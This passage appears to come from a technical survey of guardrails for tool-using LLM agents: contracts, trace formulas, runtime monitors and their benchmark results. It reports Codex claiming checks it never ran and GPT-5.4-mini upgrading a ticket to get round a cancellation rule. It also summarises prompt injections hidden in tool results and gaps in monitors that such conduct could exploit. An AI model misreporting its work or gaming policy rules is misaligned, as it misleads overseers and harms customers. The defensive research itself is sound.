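They then tested whether the faults occur in running systems. Two faults needed no model reply. For the other 58, they used deepseek-v4-flash and tried up to ten ways of eliciting the bad reply. Of these faults, 36 occurred. JARVIS, which chooses among other AI models and tools, picked one outside its list of candidates in all five runs, with no attacker. In the browser agent Skyvern, a policy check correctly denied a click every time, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision. The coding agent Codewhale runs text as Python if the reply contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused a malicious request but mentioned the marker in its explanation,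 and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

These tests show that 38 of the 60 faults can occur, but not how often they occur in normal use. The researchers began repeat runs after the first successful attempt, and they used one model for all the systems instead of each system's own. In 15 of the 22 cases where the fault did not occur, the model or its provider's safety layer had refused to produce the bad value. A developer who switches models could lose that protection even if the program's code stays the same.

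For each of the 38 faults, the researchers wrote a patch of between 1 and 366 lines that enforced the missing constraint. The patches stopped the original attack in every case and a variation of it in 35. They closed 23 faults completely. Many of the others needed a judgement about meaning or stronger isolation than a small patch could provide. The systems' existing tests could run for only 19 of the patched faults, and they all passed. There is less evidence that the other 19 patches leave normal behaviour intact.

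Bug reports show that related failures do reach users. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 255 reports from four projects in which the failure depended on both a particular model reply and how the harness handled it. The largest group, 108 reports, consisted of silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result. In one, Codex described checks it had supposedly made with a browser's developer tools, but the log contained no such tool calls. Public reports probably undercount silent errors because users have to notice them first. The reports also don't show the failure rate per session.

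Developers do not always agree that the harness should catch these failures. They merged changes to the harness in 62 of the 255 cases and attributed 39 to the model. When a user suggested that Codex compare file versions before overwriting someone's edits, an OpenAI developer replied that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

Stricter checks can also block good replies. Chen and colleagues found 49 reports in which a reply did not fit the format the harness expected, and in 21 of them the session crashed. One fix in the framework LangChain loosened a check that required YES or NO so that it would accept "Not relevant (NO)". Weng and colleagues' gap rate does not count good replies that were blocked, because they looked for checks that were absent or too weak.

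## Preconditions and postconditions on tool calls

A program can discard a bad model reply with little harm because the reply is only text, but a tool call may move money or delete a file. The call's precondition has to stop a harmful call before the tool runs, and its postcondition has to determine whether the agent may rely on the result. Two systems from 2026 build agents around such pairs of conditions. ToolGate, from January, checks each call against a record of what the agent has established so far. Soteria, from November, adds rules that link several calls and verifies the agent's plan before the first call.

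### ToolGate's trusted state

Most agents keep what they have learned as text in the prompt, where a guess can look the same as a fact. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, add a separate record, the trusted symbolic state S. Each entry has a key, a value and a type. For the refund agent, one entry might be "order value, 80, number". Each tool t has a contract

{P_t} t {Q_t}

where P_t is a test on S, and Q_t is a test on S together with the result that the tool returned. One step of the agent works as follows.

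1. The model reads a summary of S and either answers the user or describes the kind of tool it needs.
2. Two small models search the tool collection for the ten most relevant candidates and score them.
3. The harness removes every candidate whose precondition is false in S and rescales the other scores. If three tools scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first fails its precondition, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.
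4. The harness fills in the arguments for one of the remaining tools and runs it.
5. The harness tests the result against Q_t. If the result passes, the harness updates S and shows the result to the model. If it fails, S stays as it was, and the harness discards the result, rules out that tool and tries the next candidate.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather service returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the postcondition also requires a humidity figure, so the harness rejects the result and calls a second service. This is arguably a false rejection, since the user didn't ask about humidity, and it requires one extra call.

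The postcondition for a video search could also cause a false acceptance. It requires a list of results in which every video has a title and a link, and an empty list passes because it contains no video that lacks either. Empty results were the most common fault that postconditions caught in one of the paper's benchmarks, so other contracts must have tested for them explicitly.

### How an invariant survives a whole run

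Liu and colleagues use induction to argue that a property of S can hold throughout a run. Let Inv(S) be the statement that the refunds recorded in S add up to no more than the order's value. The argument has a starting point and a step:

- Inv(S₀) holds for the initial state S₀.
- Suppose Inv(S_k) holds after k steps. If the harness rejects the next result, then S_{k+1} = S_k and the invariant still holds. If it accepts a result r, then S_{k+1} = Update_t(S_k, r), and the invariant holds provided that accepted updates never break it.

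Suppose an €80 order has already had €30 refunded, and the postcondition requires the new refund to be at most €50. A result reporting a €50 refund passes and raises the recorded total to €80, while one reporting €60 fails and leaves the total at €30. The total stays within the €80 limit in both cases, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.

The proof assumes that S₀ satisfies the invariant and that every tool's contract is sound, meaning that S still satisfies the invariant after any accepted result. The second assumption is much harder to establish because soundness has to be shown separately for each tool. Liu and colleagues work through a contract for a file-listing tool but do not report proving soundness for the thousands of tools in their tests.

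The invariant also concerns the record, which can differ from the world. By the time the harness rejects the €60 result, the tool has already paid the money. S shows €30, while the customer has received €90. The refund contract described earlier avoids this by checking the proposed amount before the tool runs. In ToolGate, however, the precondition is a test on S alone, and the published algorithm applies it before the arguments exist. It can require that the agent has looked up the order, but it cannot object to the €60. (The paper's own figures list made-up arguments among the faults that preconditions caught, so the tested program may have worked differently from the published algorithm.)

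### ToolGate in tests

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks. ToolBench draws on more than 16,000 web services, and MCP-Universe connects agents to live servers. They compared ToolGate with five alternatives, including ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and ToolChain*, which searches over sequences of calls and was usually the strongest of the five.

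On MCP-Universe, ToolGate came first for every model in all three kinds of task tested, though often by small margins. With GPT-5.2, its success rates correspond to 15 of 33 repository-management tasks and 36 of 40 financial tasks, compared with 13 and 34 for ToolChain*. On ToolBench, its pass rates with GPT-5.2 ranged from 85.5% to 93.0%, about three points higher than ToolChain*'s.

Switching off the checks had a larger effect. With GPT-5.2, average success on MCP-Universe was 57.0% for the full system, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. Some of the postconditions' benefit probably comes from retrying, since the harness tries another tool after a rejection. The paper does not compare postconditions with blind retries, which would separate the effect of retrying from that of the checks themselves.

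ToolGate's checks rejected 29.4% of all attempted tool calls on MCP-Universe, 17.6% through preconditions and 11.8% through postconditions. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these rejections were mistaken or how many bad results passed. With GPT-5.2 on ToolBench, ToolGate reduced the average number of tool calls from 6.78 to 4.21. The paper does not report token use or monetary cost.

### Soteria's rules about the trace

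Soteria's tool contracts test the arguments of a call, so the precondition of a payment tool can require a positive amount. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, then add policy specifications, which are formulas about the whole trace. They use first-order logic, which can express "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). One rule states that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation:

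∀ c₁: Cancel. ∃ c₂: LookUp. c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ id(c₂) = id(c₁)

For every cancellation c₁, there is an earlier (≺) lookup c₂ with the same reservation number. If a customer has two bookings, the agent must look up each one before cancelling it.

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up RES123 | Look up RES456 |
| 2 | Cancel RES123 | Cancel RES123 |

Each trace contains one cancellation, so the formula is true only if a matching lookup comes before that cancellation. In the compliant trace, step 1 is a matching lookup, so the formula is true. In the violating trace, the only earlier lookup is for RES456, so no c₂ fits and the formula is false. Looking up RES123 after the cancellation would not change this. A precondition that tested only the cancellation's arguments could not distinguish the two traces, because the call is identical in both.

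Formulas can also link one call's result to another call's arguments. He et al. give the example of a refund whose amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, which would rule out an amount the model made up.

### Verifying the plan before the first call

Soteria applies Hoare's method to a program that a language model writes, since the method cannot be applied to the model's weights. The model first writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a diagram of states connected by tool calls and by conditions that decide which branch to take. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks the plan.

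Suppose the plan for a cancellation looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise refuses. At each point, the verifier keeps a description of everything that could be true there. After a tool call, it adds the tool's postcondition, and after a branch, it adds the branch's condition. It uses this description to check three properties:

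- Every tool call satisfies its precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck. If its two branches covered "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have nowhere to go.
- Every path through the plan satisfies the policy specifications. For this check, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path and tests the formulas wherever the plan can end.

The example plan fails the third check. Another airline rule requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, and the plan never does so. Soteria returns the error to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

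Soteria shortens plans with a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies only on the sub-plan's contract, much as Hoare's chaining rule uses only the condition shared by two programs. In tests on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended in a verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. Plans cannot loop back to an earlier state, and the proof holds only if each tool behaves as its contract states.

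### Enforcement while the agent works

A second model call can still depart from a verified plan. By default, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps as guidance and leaves it free to choose another tool. A monitor checks each proposed call. It tests the precondition, adds the call to a copy of the trace and evaluates the formulas. In the violating trace above, it would block the cancellation of RES123 and explain why. The agent could then look up RES123 and try again. (Rules about something the agent must do later, such as reading a file back after writing it, have to wait until the end of the task.)

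A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan. It requires a fully verified plan and can block harmless calls. For example, if the customer asks about RES456 while the agent is about to cancel RES123, strict mode blocks the extra lookup, which the default mode allows.

He and colleagues tested the default mode on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks were 50 airline and 114 retail conversations from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures with files and other software. They compared it with no guardrail, NeMo Guardrails (in which a second model judges each call), and two systems that check written rules at run time, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, with and without Soteria.

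| Benchmark | Method | Completed | Completed with no violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No guardrail | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| Airline | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Retail | No guardrail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
| Retail | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | No guardrail | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
| Toolathlon | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

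Soteria had no violations with any model, while no alternative kept more than 93% of tasks free of them. It had the highest rate of tasks completed without a violation in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. If violations are ignored, however, Opus completed more tasks on Toolathlon without a guardrail. How much a violation matters depends on the rule. Some rules prevent serious damage, such as the ban on deleting database tables, while others only require good habits, such as listing a directory before writing to it.

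Soteria made a new plan at every turn of a conversation, so airline and retail tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with no guardrail. Toolathlon tasks needed only one plan and cost less than with no guardrail for all four models. For Opus, Soteria raised the cost per task completed without a violation from about $0.61 to $0.90 on airline tasks, but lowered it from $0.80 to $0.71 on retail tasks and from about $8.40 to $2.30 on Toolathlon.

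Much of the gain in completed tasks seems to come from guidance. Without a guardrail, Opus often gathered everything it needed for a retail order and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. When given Soteria's plan, it made the change in all of them.

The proof alone did not eliminate violations, but adding the monitor did. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan had a 44% success rate and 13 violations. Verifying the plan resulted in 46% and 10 violations, adding sub-plans in 50% and 12, and then adding the monitor in 60% and none. He et al. did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much verification contributes once the monitor is running.

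The size of the advantage is also uncertain, since most results come from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini. To save money, they allowed only three revisions of each plan. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in rule-following was clearer, with Soteria following the rules in 100% of tasks and AgentSpec in 91.2%.

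### A proved predicate and its intended meaning

He and colleagues calculated Soteria's 100% figure by counting violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforced. The figure shows that the monitor worked, but it cannot reveal a rule that they formalized wrongly or left out.

At least one formula is looser than the policy it encodes. The airline owes each passenger $100 for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. In the published list, one formula accepts either amount and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but none connects the amount to the reason. For two passengers on a delayed flight, the policy gives $100, but the formulas would also accept $200. A plan that overpays could therefore be validly proven to satisfy the formulas.

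Cancelling a ticket after the time limit is a harder case because business-class tickets are exempt from the limit. In one run without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy does not permit. The cancellation formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that the customer has not flown, and cancel without breaking any of the 24 airline formulas. To prevent this, someone has to anticipate the workaround and write a rule against it.

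*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a design in which each tool call gets a Hoare-style action certificate, written for the proof assistant Lean 4. A certificate contains the action, its arguments and the states before and after, together with proofs that the precondition held, that the postcondition holds, and that executing the action leads from the first state to the second. Certificates form a chain when each one starts from the state in which the previous one ended. If any precondition fails, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, rejects the whole chain.

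Koomullil proves that every step in such a chain is safe. The proof is axiom-free, meaning it relies on no unproved assumption beyond the kernel itself. But people still write the predicates, such as "the user owns this file", and choose the file-system model that the predicates apply to. Koomullil states that the proof guarantees that the property is computed correctly, but not that "the property is the right one".

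In a small experiment, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into an agent's work in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment. The Lean-based gate blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The gate's 67% block rate was well below the 95% target. The gate also allowed all six legitimate destructive operations, but six are too few to show that false rejections are rare.

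All six unsafe operations that got through satisfied every predicate that applied to them. Five were deletions within a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion as intended. The other operation that got through moved a recently changed file, and the contract for the "move" tool had no condition on a file's age. Koomullil could trace each miss to a specific gap in the predicates, which makes the misses easier to fix than a model judge's unexplained mistake. But Koomullil knew beforehand that all 18 operations were unsafe. In normal use, when an operation passes every predicate, there is no such sign that a condition is missing.

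### Who writes the contracts

Liu and colleagues took descriptions of their tools from official documentation, but they do not say who or what wrote the contracts. A model wrote Soteria's contracts, and people then went through each policy clause by clause to check them and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the test results, He and colleagues still had to correct formulas that misstated the policy and add others. A company could audit its own traces in the same way, but some of the mistakes would already have reached customers.

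In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested how well models can draft simpler contracts that list what a tool requires, what it produces, and its risk level. For example, a tool that changes a calendar entry requires the entry's identifier and produces an updated entry. A harness can use such contracts to show the agent only the tool it needs next. If a contract is too strict, the harness hides a tool the agent needs, and if it is too loose, the agent sees tools that are irrelevant or premature.

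Claude Opus 4.8 drafted contracts for 100 invented tools from their documentation and records of their use. With these contracts, agents completed 98.0% of 102 tasks, one task fewer than with the correct contracts (99.0%). Agents used 2,528 tokens on average, compared with 26,172 when they saw all 100 tools.

This is much easier than formalizing an airline's policy, because the model had to choose from a fixed vocabulary of conditions and the records came mainly from correct solutions to tasks in the same test environment. Records of successful runs are good evidence of what a tool produces, because one can compare the states before and after, but they are weaker evidence of what it requires. If a customer had passed the identity check in every recorded refund, the records could not show whether the refund tool needs that check. Failed calls would help, but the experiments used few of them.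 Records of a tool's behaviour also cannot reveal a rule that exists only in the company's policy. For example, the policy may limit refunds to the order price even though the tool will refund €90 on an €80 order.

### When a tool departs from its contract

A contract describes what a tool should do, but the tool may do something else after a software update or a fault. ToolGate and Soteria respond differently to a result that fails its postcondition. ToolGate tries another tool, which is sensible for a weather report but could be costly for a payment. If a refund tool pays €30 but leaves out the confirmation number, ToolGate rejects the result, records no refund and may pay the €30 again through a second tool.

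Soteria stops the run when a contract turns out to be false, because its plan was verified on the assumption that the contract was true. Stopping prevents a second payment but cannot reverse one already made. After a technical failure such as a network timeout, Soteria lets the agent try again. A timeout doesn't show whether the payment went through, so the harness should check the account before allowing another attempt.

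A tool can also do more than its contract declares. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, point out that a harness is only as reliable as the contracts it depends on. They propose comparing each tool's actual output with its declared effects and dropping any undeclared effects from the harness's record. This prevents later steps from relying on those effects, but does not undo changes the tool has already made elsewhere.

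None of these checks would catch a tool that pays €300 but reports €30, so the harness still has to compare the tool's reports with the payments database.

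## Contracts on the order of events in a session

A shop's rules may require a manager to approve a refund beforehand and the agent to notify the customer afterwards. Soteria checks trace formulas against a plan and then against each call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which needs no plan. ContrAgent follows the session step by step, and its contracts separate what the agent may assume about its surroundings from what the agent must do.

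### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract consists of two conditions. The assumption A concerns the agent's environment, which includes its users, its tools and any other agents. The guarantee G concerns the agent's own conduct. A session satisfies the contract if

A → G

which means that either the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, A requires a policy service to supply valid authorization information, and G requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorized limit. If the service sends an unreadable limit, an excessive refund doesn't count as the agent's violation. Meyer's preconditions divide blame in much the same way, but they apply at the start of a call, while an assumption can cover a whole session.

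Both conditions are built from predicates that ordinary code can check at each step, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool, whether the amount is at most €80, or how many calls it has made. A language model can draft the formulas from a written policy and translate them back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues tested only contracts that people had inspected.

### Four words for time

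ContrAgent's formulas use linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not". Logicians write them G, F, X and U, but this section uses words because G also stands for the guarantee.

- **always** p: p holds now and at every later step.
- **eventually** p: p holds now or at some later step before the session ends.
- **next** p: there is another step, and p holds there.
- p **until** q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

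Each agent action is one step, and a tool's result belongs to the same step as the call. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action.

Written as "(not refund) until approval", the approval rule forbids refunds before approval, but it also requires an approval to occur. A session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would violate it. Adding "or always (not refund)" makes the formula accept such sessions.

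### Why an open session needs a third verdict

The notification duty has the formula

always (refund → eventually notify)

Immediately after a refund, the agent has not yet notified the customer. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to mark the rule as either violated or satisfied at that point. If it marked the rule as violated, a harness that blocked violations would block every refund. Marking it as satisfied would hide the fact that the agent still has to notify the customer.

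Leucker and Schallhart's third verdict, "inconclusive", avoids both mistakes, but it is the only verdict possible for this rule while the session is open, because a later notification can always make up for a missing one and a later refund can always create a new duty. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same difficulty with the rule that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. They split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run ended now.

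ContrAgent works out this finer verdict for the assumption and the guarantee separately. It then gives the contract one of three values:

- **IDLE** if no continuation of the session can satisfy the assumption.
- **FAIL** if the assumption can still hold but no continuation can satisfy the guarantee.
- **ACTIVE** in all other cases.

### One duty from refund to closing

Suppose the shop's contract contains only the notification duty and makes no assumption about the environment.

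| Event | Would the duty be met if the session ended now? | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | Yes, since there is no refund | ACTIVE |
| The agent refunds €30, which triggers the duty | No | ACTIVE |
| The agent looks up the delivery | No, the duty is pending | ACTIVE |
| The agent is about to finish, and ContrAgent reminds it to notify the customer | No | ACTIVE |
| *Either* the agent notifies the customer and the session ends | Yes | ACTIVE |
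| *Or* the session ends without a notification | No | FAIL |

The value ACTIVE covers sessions with a pending duty, sessions without one, and finished sessions in which the agent did everything right, so an operator who wants a list of outstanding duties has to check the finer verdict on the guarantee.

Under a stricter version, "always (refund → next notify)", ContrAgent issues the reminder to notify earlier, immediately after the refund, and rejects any other action. If the session ends before the notification, the requirement is unmet, because "next" requires another step to exist.

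When one session involves several customers, the formula can hold even if one of them is never notified. If the agent refunds Anna, then Ben, and notifies only Ben, that notification comes after both refunds and satisfies the formula. The rule has to link each notification to a particular refund, as Soteria's formulas do for cancellations and lookups. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a richer temporal logic that can express such links directly. In ContrAgent, the shop could avoid the problem by forbidding a second refund until the agent has sent the first notification.

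### Blocking actions and withholding results

When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent evaluates it as if it had happened, including any change to running totals. If a contract would leave the ACTIVE state, ContrAgent rejects the call and removes it from the trace. In one example, the agent has approval for refunds of up to $42 and proposes $50. This would make the guarantee fail permanently, so the refund tool never runs. ContrAgent sends the agent a message that identifies the contract, explains the problem and may suggest what to do first, such as checking the policy. A contract can instead redirect the call to a safer alternative or refer it to a person.

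ContrAgent can also enforce contracts on what reaches the agent. If the policy service returns an invalid authorization, the assumption in A → G is broken, and the contract would no longer hold the agent to its refund limit, which the shop still wants. ContrAgent can withhold the reply so that the agent never acts on it.

Withholding a tool's result doesn't undo what the tool has done. If the agent doesn't receive the confirmation of a refund, it may issue the refund again. The same can happen when ToolGate rejects such a confirmation.

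### The same contracts as a marking scheme

ContrAgent can also replay a recorded session and grade it. This requires no model and gives the same result every time. ContrAgent can no longer block anything, so it uses the final verdict. For prohibitions, Xiao and colleagues show that replay finds a violation if and only if live monitoring would have, provided the assumption holds over the whole session.

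Suppose the agent refunds €90 against a limit of €80, and six steps later the policy service sends an invalid reply. Live monitoring would have blocked the refund, because the contract's assumption still held at that point. In the replay, the invalid reply makes the assumption false for the whole session, so the contract ends as IDLE and the overpayment doesn't count against the agent. An auditor should therefore examine IDLE contracts as well as failed ones.

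### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on running agents in only one of their four benchmarks, SOPBench. It covers seven customer-service domains, such as banking and healthcare, and includes tasks that the written procedure permits and tasks that it forbids. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each domain.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Median extra time per task |
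|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the model judge prevented most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped many permitted ones. The prompt did worse on longer procedures. Agents given the prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% of those with ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% whatever the number of constraints. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor cannot make the model more capable.

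Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably follow a long prompt better. Xiao and colleagues also didn't test the prompt and ContrAgent together, which is how a company would most likely use them.

The 98% figure looks less secure because the contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe traces when the researchers replayed SOPBench traces from 23 models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught only 55%. Correcting errors in the most influential predicate would have raised the overall detection rate by just 0.3 percentage points, so the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. The contracts wrongly rejected under 1% of safe traces for 19 of the 23 models, and 4.5% at worst.

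In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. ContrAgent replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and blocked calls whose target, such as a recipient's address, came from a tool result and was not legitimate for the task. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the contracts relied on the benchmark's reference solutions to identify legitimate targets, and a real deployment would not have these solutions. Contracts learned from the attacks lowered the share to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks. Replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a block. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call, for example because they only distracted the agent, so a monitor of tool calls cannot stop them.

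The other two benchmarks tested grading. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one procedural rule on each of those tasks.

That zero comes largely from one rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of retail tasks that Claude 3.7 completed correctly and without violations in all four attempts rises from 0% to 59%, almost the same as the 60% it achieved when only outcomes are scored. In the airline domain, the share rises only to 26%, compared with 36% on outcomes, so more serious procedural faults may remain there.

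Checking a call took a median of 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds in these tests. The extra tenth of a second per SOPBench task probably comes mostly from additional model calls after a rejection. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

### AgentSpec's simpler rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), one of the systems that He and colleagues compared with Soteria, is earlier and simpler. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a proposed money transfer, and the harness asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses are to stop the task, tell the model to reconsider, or carry out an action the programmer chose in advance.

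AgentSpec can enforce rules about the order of events because its conditions are ordinary functions that can read the session so far. But the programmer has to write the code that searches the session, whereas ContrAgent derives its monitor from a formula. Formulas also let ContrAgent test whether a set of contracts contains contradictory rules.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it proposed code for 422 of them. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs, of which the researchers judged 58 harmless. Another 58 programs went unflagged because they lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. In a test with a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task but lowered the completion rate for safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these results don't show how well AgentSpec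 handles unanticipated hazards. Evaluating a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds.

### Prohibitions and required actions

A harness can enforce "no refund before approval" just by blocking actions. Any violation would occur at a specific step, which the harness can refuse. The rule then holds even if the model does nothing further. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

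The notification duty is not a safety property, because no single step breaks it. Refusing actions cannot produce a notification, and halting the session before the notification is sent breaks the duty.

Adding a deadline only partly solves the problem. As Schneider points out, a promise of eventual access to a resource becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time. The shop could require a notification within three actions of a refund, and the harness would block any third action that was not a notification. But the customer would still hear nothing if the agent kept proposing other actions until its budget ran out, or simply stopped.

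The harness could send the notification itself. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes monitors that can insert actions as well as suppress them, and so can enforce some required actions. However, *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) lists sending an email among the actions that a monitor can block but not insert. A shop that has a standard message and the customer's address could still insert the email, for instance with an AgentSpec rule that runs when the agent finishes. If the message has to explain why the customer received only part of the money, the harness again depends on a model to write it.

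The shop can also make the duty a condition of a later action that the harness can block. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents' add-on skills, supports rules that require an agent to meet an obligation before it releases a finished product. The refund agent's harness could refuse to mark a case as resolved until the agent has notified the customer. This prevents a false record of success, but the agent may still abandon the case. Requiring the notification before the refund would prevent refunds without a notification, but the agent might then announce a refund that fails.

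Otherwise, the agent has to cooperate, and a bare refusal gives it little help. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentSpec on a task where the user asked for a business-class flight but company rules allowed only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. The test's rules didn't suggest an alternative, although AgentSpec's language would have allowed a predefined economy booking.

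The MENTOR system keeps a list of open duties. While a duty is open, MENTOR blocks the agent from finishing, adds a reminder to each tool result, and suggests a call that would make progress. With GPT-5.4 mini, the share of airline tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 34% to 61%, and the share of retail tasks rose from 21% to 40%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the retail share rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The experiments tested blocking, reminders and suggested calls together, so they don't show how much the reminders contributed.

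MENTOR can also detect an unavoidable violation earlier than ContrAgent. Suppose one contract requires a notification after every refund, and another forbids messages to the customer once the case is closed. The agent can satisfy both by notifying the customer before it closes the case. But if it closes the case and then proposes a refund, the required notification is already forbidden. ContrAgent would allow the refund because it checks each contract separately, and neither has failed on its own. MENTOR treats the session as a game between the agent and its environment, and blocks any call that would make a violation unavoidable.

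Even MENTOR cannot make the agent fulfil a duty. In the airline and retail tests, after 25 tool calls it stopped refusing the agent's request to finish, even if duties were still open.

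## Contracts that tolerate and repair violations: Agent Behavioral Contracts

ContrAgent and MENTOR block tool calls that would break a rule. Blocking suits a refund limit better than a condition such as "every reply has a professional tone". A model may break that condition on any turn, but one curt reply does little harm, and correcting it is better than ending the session. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore separates hard constraints from soft ones. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may briefly violate a soft constraint if it complies again within a set number of steps. AgentAssert, a Python library, checks these contracts on every turn.

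### The parts of a contract

Bhardwaj writes a contract as

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

Invariants (I) are conditions on the session's state, and governance constraints (G) are conditions on the agent's actions. For the refund agent, the parts could look like this.

| Part | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P, preconditions | The state at the start | The customer has paid for the order |
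| I_hard, hard invariants | Every state | Refunds on the order add up to at most €80 |
| I_soft, soft invariants | Every state | The latest reply has a professional tone |
| G_hard, hard governance constraints | Every action | The agent never calls the tool that changes prices |
| G_soft, soft governance constraints | Every action | The agent answers within ten seconds |
| R, recovery map | A broken soft constraint and the current state | If the tone is wrong, the model rewrites the reply |

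The recovery map lists a short sequence of corrective actions for a broken soft constraint. The contract's author can order several responses by severity, from changing the prompt to referring the problem to a person or ending the session. If the map has no entry for a constraint, AgentAssert reports that recovery failed and leaves the problem to a person or another program.

The contract has no separate postcondition. Bhardwaj requires only that the invariants hold in the final state, so an agent that does nothing could satisfy many contracts. The shop could still express the duty to notify customers as a soft invariant, "every refund has a notification", and allow three steps for recovery. If a notification were missing, the recovery map could trigger a reminder to the agent or a standard message.

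### (p, δ, k)-satisfaction

Language models will sometimes break soft constraints, so Bhardwaj defines compliance in terms of probability. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the fractions of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if two statements are true of sessions that start with the preconditions met:

- With probability at least p, C_hard(t) = 1 at every step.
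- With probability at least p, whenever C_soft falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Bhardwaj suggests p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3 for a financial adviser. Suppose its contract has ten soft constraints and the agent breaks two of them at step 5. C_soft is then 0.8, and it must be back at 0.9 or higher by step 8.

This definition allows frequent violations. Breaking one of the ten constraints leaves C_soft at exactly 0.9, which still meets the required level, so the agent could break the same constraint at every step and never have to recover. It could also repeatedly break two constraints for three steps and then comply for one. Every lapse would end in time, but the agent would be below the required level for three quarters of the session. A company that cares about a particular soft constraint should track it separately and limit the total number of lapses.

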